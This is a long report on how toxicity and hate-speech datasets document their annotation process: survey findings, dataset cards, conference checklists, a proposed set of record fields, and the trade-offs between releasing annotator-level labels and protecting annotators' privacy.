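Gebru and colleagues chose easier examples for their datasheets, a collection of photographs of faces and one of film reviews, because the makers had already documented both datasets so well that most answers were easy to find. These examples show what a complete datasheet looks like, but the hate speech example is a better guide to what someone documenting an older toxicity dataset can expect.

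Some researchers have extended the form. Röttger and colleagues added headings for recruitment, pay and ethics approval for their experiment on annotation instructions. Under these headings, which take up only a few lines, they reported that annotators earned at least £16 an hour and could withdraw at any point.

### How often dataset makers report these facts

Wang and colleagues found no annotator demographics for 78 of the 135 datasets they surveyed. Of the other 57, 33 reported age, 33 gender, 32 language, 18 education, 18 location and six sexual orientation. Dataset makers do not seem to choose which traits to report by their effect on labels. Kumar and colleagues found a difference in labels for LGBTQ+ participants but not between men and women, yet more datasets report gender than sexual orientation.

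The survey also found 69 datasets with no clear procedure for checking quality and 23 with no definition of what the annotators were looking for. Where makers described their checks, the most common was meeting to discuss difficult cases, which they did for 24 datasets. They trained annotators before the work started for 13 datasets and tested them for 12.

*HATEPRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) uses 34 questions to review 38 papers on hate speech datasets in 20 languages. Nine of the questions concern annotators, including their religion, their pay and whether they had access to therapy. There are also separate questions on whether guidelines exist and whether the dataset's makers published them, because a paper can mention guidelines without printing them.

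Rizwan and colleagues found that only 66% of the 38 papers they reviewed defined hate speech clearly, so the share without a definition was twice what Wang and colleagues found. The samples may explain the gap, because Rizwan and colleagues favoured much-cited papers and leading conferences but took most or all of what was available for languages with few datasets. They may also have applied a stricter standard for definitions, since Wang and colleagues accepted 71 datasets whose makers had adopted someone else's definition. Only one of the papers Rizwan and colleagues reviewed recommended how to use the labelled data.

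Bensalem and colleagues, who give the most detail about guidelines, reviewed 54 Arabic datasets. Eleven had published guidelines, and another seven came with a paper that described the instructions at length. Most of the rest offered little more than general definitions of the labels and some examples. Fifteen datasets came with no figure for agreement between annotators. Five papers stated that the annotators were paid, and two discussed their emotional wellbeing.

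| Information | Share of datasets or papers without it | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the label | 17% of 135 | Wang and colleagues |
| Definition of hate speech | 34% of 38 | Rizwan and colleagues |
| Agreement | 28% of 54 | Bensalem and colleagues |
| Quality procedure | 51% of 135 | Wang and colleagues |
| Annotators' demographics | 58% of 135 | Wang and colleagues |
| Full guidelines | 80% of 54 | Bensalem and colleagues |
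| Each annotator's labels | 89% of 54 | Bensalem and colleagues |
| Statement that annotators received pay | 91% of 54 | Bensalem and colleagues |

The percentages for Arabic slightly overstate the problem, because software labelled a few of the datasets and questions about pay or agreement may not apply to them. Incentives probably explain more of the large differences between the rows. An agreement figure takes one line, reviewers expect it, and a high one makes the dataset look good, whereas publishing the full guidelines exposes every vague definition to criticism.

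A reported agreement figure is not always usable. Three Arabic datasets have a figure but no named measure. Others have separate figures for each pair of annotators or each label, or a figure for only a sample of the data. The published values range from 20% to 100%, and the 100% is for recognising adult content, which is much easier to agree on than insults.

The Arabic review also shows that a general form can omit details that matter for a particular language. Arabic dialects differ greatly, and 37 of the 54 datasets mix them. Almost 60% of the papers did not address whether the annotators knew the dialects in the data. A dataset's creator could correctly enter "Arabic" as the annotators' native language on a data statement even if none of them could understand half of the comments.

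Reporting is uneven outside toxicity research too. In *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, Geiger and colleagues (2020) found that papers that trained classifiers on Twitter data varied widely in whether they described the labellers, the instructions they were given and how closely they agreed.

### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

People who download a dataset may never read the paper about it, so the dataset card also matters. Hugging Face's card template has an annotations subsection that covers the process, the tools and the annotators. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a card file, but 6,578 of those files were empty. Only 7,433 datasets, or 30.9%, had any text on their cards.

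These 7,433 datasets accounted for 95% of all downloads, so the typical user finds some documentation on the card. Popular datasets also had fuller cards. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86.0% had text in all five main sections of the template, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. Good documentation may attract users, or creators may improve a card once a dataset becomes popular.

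A card can have text in all five sections and still contain no information about the annotators. Annotation is one of four subsections in the section on how the dataset was created, and text in any of the four may be enough for that section to count as complete. Oreamuno and colleagues looked specifically for information about annotators and found it on few of the cards they sampled.

Yang and colleagues also asked five people to give 150 randomly chosen cards scores out of 5. The general descriptions of the datasets scored 2.92 on average, and the explanations of how makers had processed the data scored 1.21.

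### Why the survey counts are uncertain

A survey of papers can measure only what research teams reported. Wang and colleagues found only 14 papers stating that a review board had approved or exempted the work, but they note that other teams may have obtained approval without mentioning it. The same applies to training, test questions and pay, so annotators may have worked under much better conditions than the papers describe.

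The surveys also leave out some of the worst-documented datasets. Bensalem and colleagues excluded any dataset without a paper they could find, and the other two reviews of toxicity and hate speech data also rely on papers. The undocumented Russian comments on Kaggle, for example, would be excluded. Documentation across all toxicity data is therefore probably worse than these surveys suggest.

Counting versions of a dataset separately can make good practice look more common than it is. Four of the 11 Arabic datasets with published guidelines are versions of the same collection of tweets about COVID-19. If those four count as one project, eight projects published their guidelines.

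A field can also contain text without being informative. *NatCS* (2023), a collection of customer support conversations, includes a data statement with an entry for annotator demographics. The entry begins with a statement that no detailed information is available, as McMillan-Major and Bender advise, and then mentions "male and female speakers from a variety of age ranges". The entry for the speakers in the conversations ends the same way, so somebody probably copied it. A survey that checked only for text under the heading would count annotator demographics as reported.

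Surveys can also contain mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe the data from the 2019 paper by Borkan and colleagues as synthetic, but Jigsaw refers users of Civil Comments to that paper, and the comments in that dataset came from real readers of news sites.

Finally, the data people download may not match the paper. Bensalem and colleagues found four Arabic datasets whose released files differed from the published description. One contained more than 200 extra examples. In another, the number of examples, the labels and the share of offensive comments all differed. Even a full account of annotation in the paper would be of little use to someone who downloaded that file, because it would describe different data.

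### Requirements from conferences and hosting sites

Conferences have the most direct influence over researchers. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the leading conferences on language technology, has a checklist for authors with a section on human annotators. According to Bensalem and colleagues, it covers how researchers recruited annotators, whether the annotators were paid, and whether researchers warned them about risks such as offensive content. It also covers whether authors reported the full instructions and the annotators' basic demographics. Authors can answer "no" and explain why, so the checklist is more a reminder than a rule. It doesn't apply to people who post a dataset on Kaggle or Hugging Face without submitting a paper.

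A stricter rule could have drawbacks. In their 2018 paper, Bender and Friedman imagined the ACL proposing compulsory data statements in 2026 and adopting a detailed standard two years later. In this scenario, the number of papers from under-represented regions soon falls because conferences reject submissions with missing or inadequate statements. Researchers elsewhere also produce fewer new datasets, since it is easier to reuse an old one and copy its statement. Bender and Friedman therefore recommended that the field gain experience with data statements before standardising them, and offer mentoring to authors who need help.

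The scenario is invented, but the risk is plausible for toxicity data. A rule that made new datasets harder to publish could encourage people to keep using Jigsaw's comments from the 2010s, whose annotation records are incomplete.

Some conferences now require documentation that software can read. Croissant, a format that the industry consortium MLCommons released in 2024, stores a dataset's description in a standard file. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, required a Croissant file for submissions to its datasets track in 2025. An extension to Croissant has fields for annotation, but a basic file is valid without them.

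Hosting sites can generate the basic file automatically, which saves work, but the file will lack any facts that nobody entered. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted dataset makers to think about each answer. Makers who have to describe the annotators while planning a project can still recruit different ones.

It is unclear how much any of these measures has improved annotation records. Wang and colleagues note that most of the more recent papers deal with ethics at least in part. Checklists may be the reason, but general concern about ethics was also growing. Yang and colleagues see Hugging Face's template as effective because dataset makers filled in 14 of its 17 subsections more than half the time. That figure covers only datasets with text on their cards, and more than two-thirds of the datasets on the site had none. A better test would compare papers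 at one conference before and after it introduced a checklist, using the same questions for both groups.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets rules for annotation, but only for high-risk AI systems, which do not include most toxicity classifiers. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their data properly, including its annotation and labelling, and the Act also requires their technical documentation to describe the labelling procedures. These obligations were originally due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

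The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary comment moderation, so the delay makes little difference here. A company that sold a toxicity classifier to employers for screening job applicants' posts would probably come under Article 10. Even then, it would keep the documentation for the authorities and would not have to publish it, so the documentation would not help another developer who wanted to use the same dataset.

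### Why annotation records go missing

The most used toxicity datasets were released before the documentation standards or soon after them. Makers of older datasets can still write a data statement if they remember the details or kept notes. Bender and Friedman wrote both of their example statements after the datasets were built, and the hate speech example depended on conversations with Waseem over about three months. They expected that the makers of other old datasets would be unreachable or would have forgotten the details. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend starting the data statement before collecting any data, partly because people forget why they made particular decisions.

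Researchers also have to ask annotators about their ages or first languages when they collect the labels, and an ethics board may need to approve the questions first.

Dataset makers who hire annotators through another company may never learn who the annotators were. Bender and Friedman's other example is a set of 49 interviews with staff of the international tribunal for Rwanda. A professional transcription company produced the first transcripts, and the data statement has no information about the transcribers. Friedman was one of the researchers behind the interviews, so the gap did not come from carelessness about documentation.

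Privacy is a good reason to leave out some facts about annotators, especially when there are few of them. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) introduces a German hate speech dataset and describes a group of seven annotators. Six were aged 18 to 29 and one was in their thirties. Six were studying for a degree and one was a postdoctoral researcher. These details are useful, but colleagues could probably work out who the postdoctoral researcher was. Anyone who then obtained the individual labels might see how that person had judged particular comments. Bender and Friedman suggest asking annotators for permission to publish such information, and giving ranges instead of exact values.

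People often document datasets they did not make. On Hugging Face, a user can upload someone else's dataset and then have to fill in a template with many questions that only the original makers could answer. This is probably why the card for the Kaggle Toxic Comment data is full of placeholders.

*MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) presents a template for experts describing machine translation datasets made by other people. Its designers removed every question about cleaning and labelling because the experts would "most likely, not know anything on this topic". They also removed the question about who collected the data and what they earned, since dataset makers rarely publish this. Experts can still add such facts if they find them. The shorter form is easier to complete, but it does not prompt experts to ask the original makers for the missing information, even when those makers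 still have the records.

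## What should the documentation of a toxicity dataset record about its annotation?

An annotation record should contain enough for someone outside the project to check a label against the annotation rules and to have new annotators repeat the work. Most of the record fits on two pages, and dataset makers can publish nearly all of it without risk to anyone. Facts about individual annotators are the exception because they can reveal who the annotators are, though they also help researchers study disagreement.

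### The fields of the record

The table lists what a toxicity dataset's documentation should contain and what each field lets a user check. Users need the essential fields to interpret any label. The others matter for particular purposes, such as finding out whose opinions the labels reflect.

| Field | What to record | What a user can then check | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | site, dates, selection method and any context shown to annotators | how far sampling explains the share of toxic comments | essential |
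| Guidelines | full instructions, questions, answer options and examples, with a version number | whether a label follows the dataset's own rules | essential |
| Annotators | number, recruitment and languages | whether they could understand the comments | essential |
| Background | traits or experience relevant to these comments | whose opinions may be missing | depends on purpose |
| Pay and welfare | hourly pay, warnings and the right to stop | whether the work was fair, and whether low pay encouraged rushing | depends on purpose |
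| Training and exclusions | practice rounds, tests, and how many people or judgements the makers removed | whether they removed unusual opinions along with careless work | essential |
| Judgements | the number for each comment, in the data file | how many opinions are behind each label | essential |
| Agreement | a separate figure for each label, with the measure and sample | which labels are consistent | essential |
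| Aggregation | voting rule, ties and discarded comments | whether the final labels follow from the votes | essential |
| Annotator-level labels | every judgement, under a random annotator number | whether a few strict or careless people shaped the labels | essential if annotators gave their own opinions |
| Dates | when the annotation took place | whether guidelines, events or slang had changed | essential |
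| Intended use | uses the makers planned and uses they advise against | whether the labels suit a new use | essential |
| Changes | version number, with comments added, removed or relabelled | whether two papers used the same data | essential |
| Model labels | model version, prompt, settings, number of runs and human checks | whether the labels repeat a model's known mistakes | essential if a model supplied any label |

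Which details of the annotators' background are relevant depends on the comments. The checklist of Rizwan and colleagues includes whether the annotators represented the groups that the comments target, which may matter more than the annotators' average age. Some users will not want data from people who earned very little for reading abuse, so pay is worth recording even though it does not change what a label means.

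### Sampling, wording and versions

The documentation should quote the annotation instructions in full, because a summary can change their meaning without readers noticing. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) labelled Reddit conversations in six languages. They first used GPT-4o to pick out the toxic ones, about 10% of the total, but in the published prompt they asked it whether each comment was hate speech. Hate speech is a narrower category than toxicity, so comments that are rude without attacking a group are probably rarer in the data than the description suggests.

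The human annotators answered a much broader question, whether a comment might be "(perceived as) potentially toxic, polarizing, or otherwise negative" towards a person or group. "Yes" and "maybe" were a single answer option. The complaint about the deleted paragraph that ends with "Lazy" would almost certainly count. By majority vote, between 34% and 53% of the comments fell into this category, depending on the language. Schouten and colleagues attribute the high rate partly to the question and partly to the selection by GPT-4o.

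The paper also reports that the researchers selected 499 English and 503 Turkish comments for annotation, but its statistics for the finished test set cover 520 and 450. The difference may have a simple explanation, such as the researchers replacing some conversations. A list of changes would let users confirm the reason and work out which version a later paper had used.

### Agreement, votes and training

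Agreement can differ widely between the labels in a dataset, and a single overall figure can hide this. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (Kaur, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) divides 397 Punjabi songs into 2,396 segments of about 30 seconds, 158 of which were labelled by all four annotators. On these, Fleiss' kappa was 0.65 for toxicity, 0.84 for profanity and 0.25 for sentiment. It was about zero for caste-based abuse, but only two segments in the whole dataset have that label, so the figure is nearly meaningless. The documentation should give the number of positive examples beside each label's agreement figure.

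A user can check a published agreement figure with a few totals. Schouten and colleagues report how many comments received zero, one, two or three votes for "toxic". For Arabic, the numbers are 192, 101, 114 and 99. The annotators disagreed on 215 of the 506 comments, and when three people split, two of the three pairs disagree. Observed disagreement is therefore (215 × 2/3)/506, or 28%. Since 41% of all votes were "toxic", expected disagreement is 2 × 0.41 × 0.59, or 48%. That gives a kappa of 1 − 0.28/0.48, or about 0.42, which matches the published figure. The totals contain no information about any individual annotator.

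Documentation should also describe how annotators were trained, not just call them "trained annotators". The students who labelled Arabic, German, Spanish and Turkish comments for *ToxiREX* practised on two batches of five English conversations, with a feedback meeting after each batch. They probably learned the questions well, but English examples could not prepare them for an ambiguous insult in Turkish.

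### Labels that a model produced

GPT-4o labelled the roughly 125,000 training comments in *ToxiREX*, while people labelled the test set of just under 3,000. The data file should have a column for the source of each label, so that users who merge the two sets can still tell which labels came from people.

Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026), in *When Hate Meets Facts*, give a fuller account of a model's part in annotation. They labelled whether claims in posts from a white supremacist forum merited fact-checking. One expert labelled every claim, and one language model labelled each claim three times. When the model's three answers all differed, or when its majority answer differed from the expert's, a second expert decided. That expert saw the labels in random order, without knowing which came from the model.

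The paper includes the prompts, the model versions and the temperature, a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary. The researchers tried 12 models with two prompts each, and the best agreed with the first expert on just under 60% of claims, with a kappa of 0.37. This implies that the second expert had to settle roughly two in five labels, a lot of human work for a dataset that someone might otherwise describe as "labelled with a language model".

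Ocampo and colleagues chose only models with public weights so that others could repeat the labelling. If OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, nobody will be able to reproduce its labels, even with the exact prompt. Dataset makers who use a closed model should therefore save its raw answers.

### The record filled in for two datasets

The table shows the record for two sets of labels on some of the same Wikipedia comments. The first set comes from the 2017 Kaggle Toxic Comment data, and the second from Pachinger and colleagues, who relabelled 1,983 of those comments. "Unknown" means that the main published descriptions do not give the fact.

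| Field | Relabelled comments (2025) | Kaggle Toxic Comment data (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | drawn from the Kaggle data: non-toxic comments, and toxic ones without severe labels | Wikipedia comments; selection method unknown |
| Guidelines | definitions of all labels published | instructions attributed to the competition exist; unknown whether the annotators saw that version |
| Annotators | master's students in data science, roughly 33 to 45 of them judging by the workload; at least upper-intermediate English | about 5,000 crowdworkers for toxicity; unknown for the subtypes |
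| Background | 30% registered as female; most aged 19 to 26; most from Eastern Europe | some facts about the toxicity annotators on Figshare; unknown for the subtypes |
| Pay and welfare | course credits; free to stop; ethics committee review | unknown |
| Training and exclusions | unknown | unknown |
| Judgements | usually five per comment | on Figshare for toxicity; unknown for the subtypes |
| Agreement | alpha 0.57 for toxicity, 0.05 for vulgar passages, −0.05 for the targets of insults | users can calculate it for toxicity; unknown for the subtypes |
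| Aggregation | non-toxic with at most one toxic vote and at least two others; two toxic votes against two or three discarded; most other comments toxic | majority vote; treatment of ties unknown |
| Annotator-level labels | released | released for toxicity only |
| Dates | unknown; paper published November 2025 | unknown; before the competition opened in December 2017 |
| Intended use | classifiers and research that take account of disagreement | a competition to build classifiers |
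| Changes | unknown | unknown |
| Model labels | none reported | none reported |

A reader of the newer record can work out a comment's final label from the votes. Suppose five students rate the "Lazy" comment. If one calls it toxic, it enters the combined data as non-toxic. If two do, the rule discards it, and if three do, it is labelled toxic. A user who prefers a simple majority can recalculate every label, which is impossible for the Kaggle subtypes.

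The newer record also omits when the students did the work and whether they had a practice round. Its makers could probably add these details in a few minutes, but the people who could fill the gaps in the older data's record may no longer be available.

### Documenting an old dataset

People who did not make a dataset can still write much of its documentation years after its release. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021), for example, provides a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of books widely used to train language models. "Documentation debt" is the work that builds up when people release and reuse data without describing it.

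The first step in documenting a toxicity dataset is to find its earliest release and every paper that describes it. Comparing the number of comments and the share of toxic labels in each copy with the figures in each paper shows which copies match which paper. The data files may also contain unanalysed vote counts or annotator numbers, which the writer can use to calculate agreement between annotators.

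The next step is to contact the dataset's makers as soon as possible. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) gives staff turnover and "collective amnesias" as reasons why documentation helps most when a team has to maintain old data. Specific requests are more likely to succeed than a general one, since a maker who has forgotten the details may still have a screenshot of the task or an invoice from the crowdsourcing platform that gives the dates and total pay.

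The writer can then have new people relabel a sample, as Smetanin did with the Russian comments, and report the results separately from the original record. Every entry should give its source and distinguish what the makers stated from what the writer worked out. "The makers did not record this" and "the makers did not reply" are more useful than a blank. A record for the Russian comments could already give the two source sites, the two conflicting counts of toxic comments and Smetanin's results, with "unknown" for nearly everything else.

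Researchers may keep using a flawed dataset even after a correction is published. German Credit, a dataset used to study fairness in algorithms, circulated for decades with serious coding mistakes. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes how a 2019 report corrected them and found that the data do not contain each person's sex, although researchers had assumed they did. Many later papers still used the old version and analysed sex as if the data included it. Anyone who documents a toxicity dataset after its release should therefore ask every site that hosts a copy to link to the new record from the download page.

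New labels and corrections should also use the original comment numbers, so that users can match them to the data they already have. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a large document collection, does the same and gives each set of annotations a version number, because several of the sets replace figures from earlier papers.

### What copies should keep

Someone who uploads a copy of a dataset may not know how the annotators worked, but can still pass on what the source provides. The copy should include the whole annotation record and the guidelines, not just a link to them. It should also keep the original comment numbers, vote counts, any annotator-level labels and the licence, and identify the exact version it came from.

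The uploader should then list every change. The Hugging Face copy of the ok.ru comments merges toxicity classes, and users could have learned what they were missing from one sentence about it. If the uploader cannot fill in a field, "not stated at the source, checked in December 2026" is much better than a template's placeholder, because the next user then knows that somebody looked.

### The case for releasing every judgement

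Prabhakaran and colleagues argue that annotators are not interchangeable, so dataset makers should release each person's labels and let users decide how to combine them. They examined eight yes/no labelling tasks from three datasets on hate speech, sentiment and emotion, and calculated the kappa between each annotator's labels and the majority labels for the same texts.

The majority labels represented some annotators far better than others. For disgust, 27 of the 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with the majority. For sentiment, agreement was similarly low for more than 450 of 1,481 annotators. Each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority, which makes agreement look better than it was. The researchers acknowledge that some of the outliers may have been careless, but a user who has only the majority labels cannot check whether they were.

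The evidence for differences between demographic groups is weaker. In the sentiment data, white annotators had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority and Black annotators 0.37, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The reported significance test implies about 2,390 scores, but the dataset had only 1,481 annotators, so some people may have been counted more than once, which would make the result look more certain than it is. The differences between men and women and between political groups were not statistically significant.

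Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that dataset makers release annotator-level labels, preferably anonymously, and add demographic information "when viable to do so responsibly". They also recommend that makers document how they recruited and selected annotators and assigned the work. Their results support releasing annotator-level labels more strongly than adding demographic information, because users can find annotators whom the majority overrules from the labels alone.

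### Cost and predictive value

A team can release the judgements it already has by adding one file, so cost is a poor reason to withhold them. Collecting more judgements is expensive, though. If all four Punjabi annotators had labelled every song segment, they would have made 9,584 judgements instead of 2,870.

Demographics may predict little about how a person labels, which is a better objection to publishing them. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on five datasets in which people rated texts for qualities such as offensiveness and politeness. Adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved predictions for people whose other ratings were in the training data, but a random number identifying each annotator improved them much more. For people not in the training data, the four traits made almost no difference.

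The gains came mainly from annotators with a unique combination of traits, whose profiles worked like annotator numbers. Demographic details therefore helped most in the cases where publishing them is most dangerous, because they single out one person. The same effect may explain the gains from full profiles in Zhang and Çöltekin's study, where they raised F1 on a hate speech dataset from 0.608 to between 0.687 and 0.725.

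Annotators' opinions may be more informative than their demographics. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) reports that detailed demographics added little to predictions of toxicity ratings beyond what survey answers provided. But answers about politics or hate speech are at least as sensitive as age or gender, so recording opinions instead of demographics would not solve the privacy problem.

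### The risk of identifying annotators

*Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that, for medical data, random annotator numbers alone carry little risk because linking a number to a person requires considerable prior knowledge and effort. The argument is weaker for toxicity data, because someone's ratings of comments about Islam or gay people may reveal a great deal about their private views, while a doctor's reading of an X-ray reveals little.

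The risk grows quickly as makers add traits. Suppose a dataset has 4,000 annotators and gives their age in five bands, gender in two categories, education in four levels and whether they are native speakers. That allows 80 combinations, with an average of 50 people in each. Adding the annotator's country, with 50 possible values, raises this to 4,000 combinations, with an average of one person in each. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, estimated that 15 demographic attributes would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Toxicity datasets rarely publish that many attributes, but they also have far fewer annotators than the United States has people.

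The average risk of being identified understates the risk for people with unusual characteristics. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a test of text-anonymising software, notes that rare characteristics and combinations identify people more easily than common ones. A 30-year-old female chief executive is easier to find than a 50-year-old male one. The minority annotators whom researchers most want to include are therefore often the easiest to identify.

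Free text adds to the risk. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available AI tools to link six of 24 redacted interviews with scientists to specific publications. An annotator's one-line explanation contains much less information than a scientist's interview about their research, but annotators may mention their own experiences when they explain why a comment is offensive. Dataset makers should therefore read these explanations before releasing them.

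### ToxiREX and the Punjabi songs

The two 2026 datasets handle annotators' privacy in opposite ways. Schouten and colleagues had 17 annotators, three for each language, with one person working on two languages. They published a separate entry for each annotator, with an age band, gender, country, native language, political leaning, religion and sexuality. They also gave each person's university position or degree programme and experience of toxic language.

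The researchers reported the annotators' demographics to indicate possible biases, following Vidgen and Derczynski's advice. This information has some value. For example, the three Arabic annotators came from different countries, which the researchers suggest may have affected agreement. But three people are too few to estimate how religion or sexuality affects labels, because any difference between them could be personal. Classmates and colleagues could probably recognise some of the annotators from these details, and could look up their judgements if the released labels carry the same annotator codes.

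Kaur and colleagues reported only that their four annotators were members of the research team, native speakers of Punjabi, and able to understand lyrics that mix Punjabi and English. They released one final label per segment and withheld the 2,870 individual judgements. This protects the annotators' opinions better than their identities, because readers can narrow the candidates to the handful of people on the team.

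Withholding the judgements also hides facts that have nothing to do with privacy. Of the segments, 2,238 (93%) had only one annotator each, but the released file has no column for the number of annotators. A user therefore can't separate the 158 labels based on four opinions from the rest, or tell whether one annotator was much stricter than the others, which could make some songs look more toxic merely because of who labelled them. For the shared segments, a two-to-two tie on toxicity became "toxic", and some ties on other labels were decided by whichever annotator came first in a fixed order. A column of vote counts would let users apply another rule without revealing who cast each vote.

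### Ways to protect annotators

Group totals are the simplest protection. Schouten and colleagues could have reported that their annotators were eight women and nine men, of whom 12 were students and five were staff or doctoral researchers. Readers would still learn that most came from universities, but they could not connect a trait with a language or a label. Dataset creators can partly offset this loss by comparing the groups themselves and publishing the result, though outsiders could not check it or try a different comparison. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* similarly reports only totals for the personal information its auditors found, such as Social Security numbers.

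Totals need a minimum group size, because a total of one describes a single person. *WELD* (2025), a dataset about emotions in a small workplace team, sorts its data into four levels of sensitivity and releases only the least sensitive level. It also cites a common rule that at least five people should share any combination of potentially identifying details. *ToxiREX* has three annotators per language, so no breakdown by language could meet that rule.

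Broad categories keep more detail than totals but can omit a fact that users need. Recording an annotator's age as "under 40" is safer than giving a seven-year band and probably loses little, but "native speaker of Arabic" leaves out the dialect. Dataset makers could instead report whether each comment had at least one annotator who knew its dialect, without describing any individual annotator.

Annotators should also be free to skip questions about themselves, but the published shares may then be misleading. Suppose 16 of 100 annotators are LGBTQ+ and half of them prefer not to say, while everyone else answers. The published share would be 8 of 92, or 9%, instead of 16%. Dataset makers should therefore report how many people declined each question.

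Controlled access, in which researchers apply to see the sensitive data, preserves the most information. Orlikowski and colleagues thank Deepak Kumar for access to the individual toxicity ratings behind their 2023 study. This arrangement keeps the ratings off public websites, but someone must be available to review requests, perhaps for many years. A university archive could take over from the original team, although applications would still slow down anyone checking a published result.

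For a panel as small as either of these, a sensible public release would list every judgement under its annotator's random number and report annotators' traits only as totals for the whole panel. The makers should first ask the annotators for permission and explain that colleagues who remember who labelled which batch might still recognise them. If an annotator objects, the makers can publish vote counts instead, which let users calculate agreement and choose their own voting rule.
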